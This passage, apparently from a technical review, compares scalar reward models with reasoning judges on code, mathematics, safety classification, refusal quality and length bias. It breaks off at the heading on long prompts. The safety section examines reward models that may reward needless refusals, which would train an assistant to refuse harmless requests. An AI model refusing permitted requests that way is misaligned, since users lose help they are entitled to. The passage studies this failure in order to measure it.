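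This problem should affect code more than mathematics. A judge that solves an equation and compares final answers has usually reached its verdict for a good reason. A judge comparing two programs has no single answer to check, and can easily pick the right program because of a complaint about variable names. The three large reasoning judges in the table score 13 to 18 points lower on code than on mathematics, although RM-R1's training included 8,000 pairs about code. This gap is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since most of the scalar models also score lower on code.

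The available tests provide little evidence on whether better rationales improve verdicts. In RewardBench's reasoning category, RM-R1's starting model scored 86.3%. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised this to 94.4%, and adding criteria and the chat-or-reasoning step to the prompt raised it to 96.3%. Training that also began with the 8,700 example judgments ended at 95.2%, so learning from good rationales first didn't raise the score in this category. The category's code pairs are so easy that a weakness in judging code would hardly show up.

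Chen, Gao and colleagues tried selecting rationales by quality. Their measure, R*, multiplies two averages: the mean probability the model gave to the tokens of its rationale, and the mean probability it gave to the tokens of its verdict. If these are 0.80 and 0.95, R* is 0.76. For each prompt, they kept the rationale with the highest R* among those that ended in the right verdict, and compared this with keeping one of them at random. Selecting by R* raised the three smaller models' scores in the reasoning category by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The gain is small, perhaps because R* measures the model's confidence in its rationale, which can be just as high when the model has misread a loop in the code.

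### Where an early Jev fell behind

Li and colleagues gave Jev 1.13 and GPT-6, the latter at its low reasoning setting, identical items from several benchmarks. Jev was behind by these amounts:

| Subject | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | About 0 | 21.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Mathematics | 6.0 points | 7.5 points | 16.1 points |

Subramanian summarises the gap as 9 to 20 points on tasks where a judge has to verify correctness. Li and colleagues' own breakdown by skill, pooled over benchmarks, shows a wider range, from 7 points on expert knowledge to 28 on logic puzzles, with code at 13 and mathematics at 14. The two judges were within about 2 points of each other on chat quality, refusals and checking an answer against supplied evidence.

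Bad labels don't explain the difference. A team member reviewed the JudgeBench items that at least one of the two judges had got wrong, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. When the judges disagreed and the reviewer reached a decision, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 in all nine code cases and all seven mathematics cases.

Style again accounts for part of the RM-Bench gap. When the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one, Jev's deficit grew to 21.8 points in code and 23.4 in mathematics.

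Much of the remaining variation between tests comes from how hard their items are. Li and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by how many of 13 other judges got it wrong. Where all 13 were right, Jev scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. Where at least 10 were wrong, both scored 9.6%, and many of those labels looked doubtful. Nearly all of the gap between Jev and GPT-6 came from items of intermediate difficulty. On JudgeBench, Jev was 29 points behind on items that three to five of the other judges missed, and 42 points behind on items that six to nine missed. A test made up mostly of easy or nearly impossible items will therefore show almost no gap between the two judges. It is useful for a developer to know how many of the policy's own responses are moderately hard to check.

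Li and colleagues also tested a newer scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It scored 94.0% on their RewardBench pairs, where GPT-6 scored 92.5%, but 71.1% on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 scored 93.1%. These accuracies imply that the two models agree on between 86.5% and 98.5% of the RewardBench pairs and between 64% and 78% of the JudgeBench pairs, so replacing GPT-6 with the Skywork model would change at least 22% of the JudgeBench verdicts. A scalar model trained on GPT-6's own verdicts might do better.

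### Fourteen decision models on JudgeBench

The 14 decision models in Subramanian's study include a later version, Jev 1.14. He chose six from a public leaderboard to cover a range of sizes. He then sent 100 trial requests to each of the 30 other models in a public catalogue, and kept those that responded reliably and would cost no more than $4 for the full set of tests. The published sizes range from 4 to 35 billion parameters. Some models that rank higher on the leaderboards needed hardware he didn't use, so decision models can probably do better than his best results.

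Two of the four generative judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6, had reasoning switched off and served as verdict-only judges. The other two, GPT-5.6 again and Claude Opus 5.5, had reasoning switched on. All the judges received the same rubric, which ranks correctness first, following instructions second and helpfulness third, and gives no credit for length, formatting or a confident tone. The generative judges could output only a verdict and a probability, so the two with reasoning on reasoned in a hidden phase before answering. Every judge judged each pair in both orders, and Subramanian averaged the two results.

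On JudgeBench, the decision models' scores ranged from 66.6% for Kev-4B to 84.6% for d1-ultra. Jev 1.14 scored 82.3%. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it, and Opus 5.5 scored 94.7%. The best one-pass judges were about ten points behind the best reasoning judge, a gap too large for chance alone to explain with 350 pairs.

JudgeBench covers more than mathematics and code, however, and most of the gap seems to lie elsewhere. Subramanian gives results by subject for some of the judges:

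| Subject | Kev-4B | Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Opus 5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Code | 57% | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 67% | 64% | 77% | 96% |
| Knowledge | 66% | 65% | 84% | 94% |

GPT-5.6 without reasoning is 2 points behind Opus in both mathematics and code, and 19 points behind in reasoning puzzles. JudgeBench has 56 mathematics pairs and 42 code pairs, so 2 points is about one pair. The code result is strong evidence that judging code doesn't always require written reasoning. The evidence is weaker for new problems, because JudgeBench dates from 2024 and a 2026 model may have been trained on some of its problems. Kev-4B is little better than chance in code. It is the only decision model with results by subject, so it isn't known in which subjects d1-ultra and Jev lose points.

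The score also depends on which model wrote the responses. Subramanian ran four of the strongest decision models on JudgeBench's other 270 pairs, which use answers from Claude instead of GPT-4o, and their accuracy fell from 81–85% to 74–78%. A developer whose policy resembles neither model should expect a different score.

Scores on RM-Bench have changed even more since 2025. d1-ultra scored 88.0% on all 11,943 pairs and 82.1% on the pairs where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. ReasonGRM's domain scores average 86.8%, and it scored 81.8% on those hardest pairs. The overall scores aren't exactly comparable, because ReasonGRM's average gives the four domains equal weight. Still, d1-ultra writes no reasoning and roughly matches the best reasoning judge in the 2025 tables. Subramanian doesn't split RM-Bench by subject, but it would be difficult to score 88% overall with scores near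 55% in code and 60% in mathematics. The poor results of Skywork's 2024 scalar model therefore shouldn't be taken as a limit for judges that decide in one pass. But d1-ultra compares the two responses directly, so a scalar model may not be able to match it.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

Choosing the best of many responses is harder than comparing two. Subramanian tested judges on this task with Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with many sampled responses to each prompt and a way to check which are correct. He used 16 responses for each of 60 mathematics problems from MATH and 60 short Python tasks from MBPP+. The generative judges scored each response from 1 to 100, while the decision models answered a checklist of yes/no questions about it. Both kinds of judge saw only one response at a time, much as a scalar model would.

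The table gives the share of prompts on which the top-scoring response was correct:

| Judge | MATH | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.8% | 59.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| DReX-Max | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| d1-ultra | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 75.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 94.5% | 80.4% |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96.7% | 82.3% |

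In mathematics the reasoning judges are far ahead, even though GPT-5.6 without reasoning almost matched Opus on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs. Unlike in JudgeBench, a judge here chooses among 16 responses, so it has many more chances to give a wrong one the top score. It also can't compare two solutions and look for the step where they differ. The gap is similar in the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, where judges choose among four responses. GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 75% and Opus 89%, probably on only a few dozen problems.

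Reasoning brings no visible benefit on the Python tasks. With 60 prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test could miss a moderate advantage, but not one close to the 19 points that GPT-5.6 gains in mathematics. The tasks are short, and a random choice is already right 59% of the time. Results may well differ on code that takes more tracing, as they did for Jev 1.13 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Because a result on one kind of code doesn't reliably predict another, developers should test short functions and longer programs separately before relying on a scalar model for either.

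## Testing refusals and other safety judgments

Mathematics and code problems have right answers, whereas what counts as safe depends on a policy. Safety also covers several judgments, and a scalar model can be good at one and poor at another.

The figures in this section compare models' verdicts with labels. Some of the scalar models were trained on a judge's labels, but none of the figures measures how often such a model agrees with that judge.

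### Four judgments under one name

| Judgment | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | "How do I kill a frozen program?" | "How do I read my flatmate's messages without her knowing?" |
| Is the response harmful? | "I can't help with that, but I can help you talk to her." | "She probably leaves her phone unlocked when she showers." |
| Was the refusal warranted? | "I can't help with that," in reply to the flatmate question | The same sentence, in reply to the frozen-program question |
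| Is it a good refusal? | "I can't help you read her messages. If you're worried about her, I can suggest how to raise it." | "You should be ashamed of asking." |

The first two judgments are separate because a harmful request can get a harmless response. In the third, the two responses are identical, so a model that has only learned to reward or penalize refusals will misjudge one of them. The fourth is a matter of degree, since a response can also answer the harmless half of a request and decline the rest, or discuss privacy in general without answering or refusing.

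To block harmful requests or responses, a developer needs a yes-or-no decision on each message and therefore has to set a score threshold. Training a policy to refuse well mostly requires ranking responses to the same prompt.

### Scalar models do well on the safety benchmarks

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports RM-Bench scores for twelve scalar models. Eleven score between 85.5% and 95.7% on safety, although none of the twelve scores above 71.4% in mathematics or 59.4% in code. The twelfth, SteerLM-70B, scores 51.2% on safety, but it is also close to chance in mathematics and code, so its problem isn't specific to safety.

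Xue and colleagues' own judge answers five times without reasoning and accepts the answer if at least four runs agree. Otherwise it writes out its reasoning. The table below compares the best scalar model with the best generative judge among those listed by Xue and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues.

| Safety test | Best scalar model | Best generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, safety | 95.7% (Skywork, 8B) | 94.2% (Xue and colleagues, 32B) |
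| RewardBench, safety | 92.8% (SteerLM-RM, 70B) | 92.0% (Xue and colleagues, 32B) |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 79.5% (Starling, 34B) | 82.3% (Xue and colleagues, 32B) |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.9% (Skywork, 27B) | 91.3% (LMUnit, 72B) |

Training a judge to reason about preferences doesn't change its safety score much. The model that Chen and colleagues trained to make ReasonGRM scored 88.5% on RewardBench's safety category before that training and 90.8% after it.

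RMB is the only test in the table where a generative judge leads. Its prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and its labels come from a language model. A generative judge may share some of that model's preferences, which would raise its score on RMB. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scores 95.7% on RM-Bench but 75.9% on RMB, so a high score on one safety test does not guarantee a high score on another.

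Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores highest in mathematics (89.8%) and lowest in safety (88.1%). Some of its safety errors may not be errors of judgment, because commercial models' safety filters may have blocked some requests. But the two LMUnit judges also score only 90.7% and 91.3% in safety, and they are built on open models, which a tester can run without such a filter.

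Malik and colleagues also trained five scalar models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two sets of preference data. One set contains 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled as a judge, so training on it comes close to distillation. The other contains 80,000 pairs that Skywork selected from existing collections. With GPT-4o's labels, the five models scored between 78.4% and 86.7% on safety. Each scored 5 to 9 points higher with Skywork's data.

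That looks like a loss from distillation, but the teacher's own score on these prompts is missing. GPT-4o may have made the same mistakes, or its set of labels may cover too few prompts about safety. The length of training can matter as much as the data. A model built on Qwen 2.5 scored 88.0% on safety after one pass through GPT-4o's labels and 78.4% after two. Its average over all six domains barely changed (63.4% and 63.7%), so a developer choosing by average score would have picked the version that was worse on safety.

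### Models that simply prefer refusals

A scalar model could earn a high safety score by giving every refusal a high reward. A benchmark would expose this only if it had enough items where answering is better than refusing.

RewardBench 2 has 450 safety prompts, each with one response that declines the request and three that comply. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is the refusal. A model that always preferred refusals would get nearly every item right. The 96.9% score therefore shows that a scalar model can recognise a refusal and prefer it when the request should be declined, but it doesn't show how the same model treats needless refusals.

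The complying responses may also be easy for a scalar model to identify by their style. Most recent models correctly refused these requests, so Malik and colleagues had to use weaker or deliberately unguarded models, or system prompts that got a model to comply. They also left out several kinds of request on which people disagree about what a model should do, which removes some of the hardest cases.

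RewardBench is more informative because the better response is an answer, not a refusal, in 250 of its 740 safety pairs. A model that always preferred the refusal would score 66%. Cohere's scalar model scores 92.3%, or about 57 errors. If it made all of them by preferring a needless refusal to a good answer, it would still be right on 77% of those 250 pairs. If it made all of them on the other 490 pairs, it would be right on 88% of those.

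So the better scalar models do more than reward refusals, but true figures of 77% and 100% would affect a policy very differently. Most requests to an assistant are harmless. If the reward model preferred a refusal on a quarter of the harmless requests that sound alarming, training would teach the policy to refuse them. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues split their safety scores this way. A developer who distils a judge should report agreement separately for prompts where the teacher prefers a refusal and prompts where it prefers an answer.

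### Reasoning at low false-alarm rates

Written reasoning can make a judge worse at detecting harmful requests and content, which is a different task from ranking two responses. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested the same language models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the models are verdict-only judges, but none has a scalar head.

The safety part of the study uses nine test sets. Four deal with whether a user's prompt is safe: ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and the prompts of WildGuardTest. Five deal with whether a response is safe: HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTestResponse and the responses of WildGuardTest. None deals with whether a refusal was warranted, so the results cover only the first two of the four judgments.

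Chegini and colleagues scored each item from the probabilities the model gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as its verdict. With reasoning on, they read these probabilities after the model finished its rationale. To turn reasoning off in models that reason by default, they inserted an empty thinking section.

Accuracy here is the share of items classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Recall is the share of harmful items the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Chegini and colleagues raised it until the judge flagged at most 1%, 3% or 5% of harmless items, then measured recall. Each cell in the table shows the figure with reasoning first, then the figure without it.

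| Model | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% / 80.4% | 8.1% / 31.7% | 40.2% / 59.1% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% / 81.7% | 16.1% / 39.8% | 49.6% / 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 80.2% / 81.9% | 22.3% / 39.9% | 54.9% / 63.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.8% / 80.5% | 24.1% / 36.1% | 57.8% / 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.9% / 79.4% | 30.4% / 32.6% | 59.7% / 62.3% |
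| Llama 3 8B | 77.7% / 80.0% | 29.5% / 31.8% | 55.1% / 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on safety rationales | 80.6% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 40.0% | 46.0% / 62.6% |

QwQ-32B is equally accurate with and without reasoning, but at a 1% false-positive rate it catches about four times as many harmful items without it. All nine models in the safety tests, including two small ones not shown in the table, have lower average recall at that rate when they reason. Some results on individual test sets differ from this pattern. On AegisSafetyTest, for example, K2-Think catches 40.9% of harmful prompts with reasoning and 28.4% without.

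Chegini and colleagues describe a trade-off in which reasoning raises accuracy but lowers recall at strict thresholds. Their safety results are less favourable to reasoning than this trade-off suggests. Llama 3 8B and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 are also less accurate with reasoning. For seven of the nine models, the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on any threshold, is higher without reasoning. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

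The strict threshold matters because harmful messages are usually rare. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are harmful (invented figures). At the default threshold, QwQ-32B with reasoning would catch 792 of these, but it would also flag about 173,000 harmless messages, because its false-positive rate is 17.3%. At a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate, false alarms would fall to about 10,000, and QwQ-32B would catch 81 harmful messages with reasoning and 317 without.

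### Why a confident judge is hard to tune

The explanation that Chegini and colleagues propose is that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, whether or not the verdict is right. An invented example with 100 harmless and 10 harmful messages shows the effect:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores of harmless messages | 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52 | 0.998, 0.995, 0.98 |
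| Scores of the harmful messages | 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64, 0.57, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.999, 0.994, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |
| False alarms at a threshold of 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Harmful messages caught at 0.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| Threshold that allows one false alarm | just above 0.66 | just above 0.995 |
| Harmful messages caught there | 5 | 1 |

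At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning judge is better in every respect than the judge without reasoning. But it scores its three mistakes as high as its correct verdicts, so a threshold high enough to exclude two of the mistakes also excludes nearly everything else. The judge without reasoning gives most of its mistakes middling scores, so raising the threshold removes them with the loss of fewer correct verdicts.

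To see how confidence builds during reasoning, Chegini and colleagues cut the rationale off after each token and measured the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless ToxicChat message, it rose from 9% to 99% as Llama 3 8B reasoned. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability rose steadily towards certainty. This average is limited evidence because a false alarm is by definition an item that ended above 50%, so it leaves out the many items that started high and came down. Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 new ones. The full score distributions are better evidence, since scores bunch at the extremes with reasoning and spread over the middle without it.

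Wrong labels could also account for part of the loss. The published percentages for XSTestResponse imply 368 harmless responses, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only three false alarms. If four responses labeled "harmless" were actually harmful, and a judge was rightly certain about them, the threshold would have to rise above its score for those four. Recall would collapse if nearly all the judge's correct verdicts had the same extreme score. It would fall less if the judge's scores were more spread out.

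Chegini and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the judge to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat at a 1% rate from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning on, but across the test sets the judges still did better with reasoning off. Asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. Recall based on the stated number was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, and it was zero on several test sets, perhaps because the judge used only a few distinct numbers. With the same prompt, recall based on token probabilities was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. This is a problem for developers who can't see their judge's token probabilities.

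Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the average matched the accuracy of reasoning (81.8%), and its recall at 1% was 33.9%, slightly higher than either mode alone. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the average was the most accurate option, but its recall was 33.0%, 3 points lower than without reasoning. Averaging also takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to use less.

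A student distilled from a reasoning judge might not have the same problem. It can't reproduce every verdict exactly, so its scores will probably be more spread out than the teacher's. It could then catch more harmful messages than the teacher at a 1% false-positive rate, even while often disagreeing with it. Chegini and colleagues did not train such a student. Developers who plan to use one as a filter should compare it with the teacher at the false-positive rate they intend to use, not only at the default threshold. Pass/fail labels also suit a filter better than Bradley–Terry pairs do.

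### Reasoning helps when the judge has to calculate

In the other half of the study, reasoning helped the models detect hallucinations. In this task, a judge reads a question, a source text and an answer, and decides whether the text supports the answer. On FinanceBench, which uses financial documents, QwQ-32B was right on 89.5% of items with reasoning and 60.2% without. On DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic over a passage, it scored 80.4% with reasoning and 54.7% without. The gain from reasoning on the safety sets was 0.2 points.

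Since the model and the method are the same, the difference must come from the tasks. That fits the prediction that recognising harmful text takes little step-by-step computation. But the pattern varies within hallucination detection. On PubMedQA, which covers medical research, the same model was right on 83.7% of items with reasoning and 89.6% without.

### Guard models trained to reason

A guard model is a classifier that screens the messages going into or out of an assistant. GuardReasoner, from 2025, is trained to write out its reasoning before it classifies a message. Chegini and colleagues point out that it achieved strong F1 scores, but that its developers didn't study its performance at strict false-positive rates. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it describes a judge at only one threshold, so a judge with a high F1 score can still be impossible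 to tune.

The last row of the table above gives results for Llama 3 8B after Chegini and colleagues trained it on GuardReasoner's data, which contains about 128,000 examples with rationales. The trained model was 3.7 points more accurate with reasoning on than with it off, in line with the case for reasoning guards. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning on and 40.0% with it off.

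Much of this gap appeared during training. Beforehand, reasoning lowered Llama 3 8B's recall by only 2.3 points. Training lowered its recall with reasoning by 15.7 points and raised its recall without reasoning by 8.2. So reasoning doesn't have to make a judge badly overconfident, and learning from rationales that always end in a firm verdict may cause that overconfidence. A developer who already has such a guard could easily run it without reasoning and check its recall at the required false-positive rate.

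The effect of reasoning varied widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. For the trained model, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% on OpenAI Moderation and from 65.4% to 75.1% on WildGuardTest's responses. It lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 70.9% on HarmBench and from 95.7% to 84.8% on XSTestResponse. Developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about reasoning, depending on which test set their traffic resembles.

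Reasoning guards are also easier to adapt when the policy changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a written policy along with the message and reason about whether the message breaks it. A developer can change the policy by editing the text, whereas a trained classifier needs new labels. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than these models. A one-pass classifier also takes less compute, so it may be the better choice for a stable policy with plenty of labels. When a policy is new, a reasoning guard can screen messages at first and label the data for a classifier that later replaces it.

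### Grading how a model refuses

The safety benchmarks above mostly compare refusing with complying, so they barely test the fourth judgment, whether a refusal is good. Ordinary preference data may not teach this judgment well, because two refusals can differ only in tone, and annotators without clear instructions may disagree about which tone is right.

OpenAI described one solution, rule-based rewards, in 2024. It divides the judgment into small propositions about the response, such as "it contains a brief apology" or "it passes judgment on the user". A language model grades each proposition, and the method adds a weighted sum of the grades to the score of an ordinary scalar reward model:

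total reward = r(x, y) + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Here g₁, g₂ and so on are the grades, and the weights determine how much each proposition counts. As an invented example, suppose the scalar model gives a score of 1.2 to the shaming refusal in the first table and 1.0 to the polite one. Apologizing has a weight of 0.5 and passing judgment a weight of −1. If the polite refusal gets grades of 0.9 for apologizing and 0.05 for passing judgment, its total is 1.0 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 1.40. If the shaming one gets 0.2 and 0.9, its total is 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.40, so the polite refusal now ranks higher.

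The grader only has to recognise features visible in the text, because people have already decided which features matter for which requests. A verdict-only judge or a decision model could plausibly grade propositions about these features without written reasoning. If a developer's scalar model agrees with its teacher on whether to refuse but not on how, adding a few graded propositions may be simpler than replacing the model with a reasoning judge.

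## Testing long responses and long prompts

A judge may prefer an answer just because it is longer, miss an error in the middle of a long answer, or lose track of a long prompt. Accuracy on a set of long texts doesn't distinguish between these problems, so each needs its own test.

| Problem | What stays the same | What varies | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the longer answer | The question and the substance of both answers | How wordy each answer is | The winner changes with wordiness |
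| Missing a buried error | The kind of error and the text around it | The error's position and the response's length | Accuracy depends on position or length |
| Losing track of the prompt | The question and both responses | How much irrelevant text the prompt contains | The verdict changes as text is added |

Nearly all the published results are accuracies, and none measures agreement between a scalar model and its teacher.

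### Preferring the longer answer

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) compared the length of 4,000 responses with their scores from a reward model trained on human preferences, and found a strong correlation. Preference data contributes to this because longer responses are overrepresented among the preferred ones, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes. But a correlation doesn't prove that a model is biased, since longer responses may be better.

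In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from quality using school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that ignores padding should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

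None of the five scalar models that Fein and colleagues tested passed their test for length bias. An older one, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were concise but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. However, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the padded answers, and if it introduced mistakes, a reward model would be right to give some of those answers lower scores.

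The correction they propose is simple. They subtract the average last hidden state for concise answers from the average for padded ones and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents padding. They then remove that direction from every hidden state h:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

In a scalar model with a linear output layer, this correction is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − (w · p)p. A developer can make the change once, and the model takes no longer to run. The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

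RM-Bench allows a similar comparison, although its more elaborate answers differ in formatting as well as length. The usual measure is accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate minus accuracy on pairs where the right answer is more elaborate. Subramanian measured this gap on a sample of 1,350 pairs for all his decision models and on the full set for four of them, including pplx-decider, a 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity.

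| Judge | Gap on the sample | Gap on all 11,943 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | −11.3 points | Not tested |
| Jev 1.14 | −12.9 | −9.1 |
| Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | −19.2 | Not tested |
| d1-ultra | −19.6 | −10.3 |
| DReX-Max | −21.7 | −13.2 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | −23.3 | −17.0 |
| Kev-4B | −26.0 | Not tested |

All seven are one-pass judges, so written reasoning can't explain the differences between them. The gaps shrink by 4 to 9 points on the full set, which suggests that small differences in the sample mean little. By the same measure, the Skywork and INF scalar models, whose accuracies were given earlier, have gaps of −42 and −47 points on the full set.

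A large gap doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference for elaborate answers, because the gap also depends on how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge scores the right answer q higher than the wrong one, then adds a bonus of 0.5 to whichever is more elaborate. Suppose also that it picks the right answer with probability σ(q + 0.5) when that answer is the more elaborate one, and σ(q − 0.5) when it isn't. With q = 1, these probabilities are 82% and 62%, a gap of −20 points. With q = 3, the same bonus produces a gap of only −5 points. Improving a scalar model's ability to recognize correct answers may therefore shrink the gap even if its preference for length stays the same. Giving Kev-4B a trusted reference answer removed its gap.

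A test on CALM, a collection of answer pairs in which the worse answer has been lengthened, supports this reading. Subramanian counted how often a judge's verdict stayed the same after the lengthening. GPT-5.6 kept its verdict on 97% of pairs, both with and without reasoning, and Kev-4B, the judge with the largest gap in the table, kept its verdict on 99%. Padding apparently does little when one answer is clearly worse. Style has more influence in RM-Bench because the right and wrong answers there differ only subtly.

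Perhaps a reward model should not ignore length altogether. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that reduced the correlation between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

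Replacing a scalar model with a judge that follows a rubric doesn't necessarily stop responses from getting longer either. *Reward Bias Substitution* discusses one set of rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of these criteria.

In distillation, the student should match the teacher's preference for length, whatever it is. If the teacher prefers the longer response on 60% of pairs and the student on 75% (invented figures), the student has learned a stronger preference for length than the teacher's. A developer can detect this by measuring agreement separately for pairs where the teacher chose the longer response and pairs where it chose the shorter one.

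### Scalar models on long responses

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on responses that average about 3,000 tokens. A model must pick the best of four responses in question answering, chat, writing and answering from retrieved documents, and the better of two in the reasoning category, which is mathematics.

| Model | Kind | Overall | Mathematics |
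|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4% | 80.1% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6% | 90.2% |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 72.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9% | 73.1% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models do better overall, but the best scalar and generative models perform equally well. Long responses alone are evidently not a reason to prefer a generative judge.

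They also argue that scalar models are limited to about 70% in mathematics because they can't write out their reasoning. Most scalar models in the table do score near 70%, but the smallest scores 78.7%, slightly above GPT-4.1. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash scores much higher. Its lead may well come from reasoning, but one model's lead doesn't show that scalar models have such a limit.

Outside mathematics, the labels come from language models. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored every response against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to agree that the chosen response was the best. When GPT-4o picked directly from all four responses, it chose the labelled winner only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the category. The same model can evidently reach different verdicts on long responses when the procedure changes. A model trained on another model's criterion-by-criterion scores may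 therefore disagree with that model's direct choices, even if it has learned its training labels well.

The labelled winners are also longer on average than the losers. In question answering, winners average 1,463 tokens and losers 1,013. Huang and colleagues reasonably suggest that detail has value in long answers, but a model could raise its score here by picking the longer answer.

Generative judges did much worse when they scored each response separately. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 40.8%. Ties are again the cause, and here a tie for first place counts as an error. A developer who used such scores as training labels would get many ties, which don't show which response is better.

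### Missing a buried error

To test whether judges notice a single false statement or harmful phrase in a long response, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted the false or harmful text into one copy of each response, and similar but true or harmless text at the same place in the other. The two copies are equally long and both contain an insertion, so a judge can't identify the better one by its length or by an awkward transition.

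GPT-4o and one scalar model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, judged 7,200 such pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy was fairly high for responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally declined as responses grew. It was lowest when the error was in the middle of the response. The scalar model's accuracy depended less on length but was higher for errors near the end.

One possible reason, according to Huang and colleagues, is that the texts in a training pair differ mainly towards the end, because both begin with the same prompt. The model may therefore learn to focus on the later part. If so, a policy trained against this scalar model would lose less reward for an early mistake than for a late one.

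The scalar model's steady accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of inserted errors grows with length, from one in a 1,000-token response to eight in an 8,000-token response. Suppose a model notices each error independently with probability p and guesses when it notices none. Its accuracy with n errors is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ/2. A hypothetical accuracy of 80% would mean the model notices 60% of errors when each response contains one, but only 11% when each contains eight. Real errors aren't independent, but a model with steady accuracy could still be getting much worse at finding any particular error. A developer should therefore insert exactly one error at every length.

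The test also says little about reasoning, because it compares only two models, which differ in much else.

Huang and colleagues also trained scalar and generative reward models on 30,000 preference pairs, divided into four groups by response length. The scalar models did about equally well on the benchmark whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer responses. The scalar result is encouraging for distillation, since teacher labels on shorter responses take less compute to produce.

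### Losing track of a long prompt

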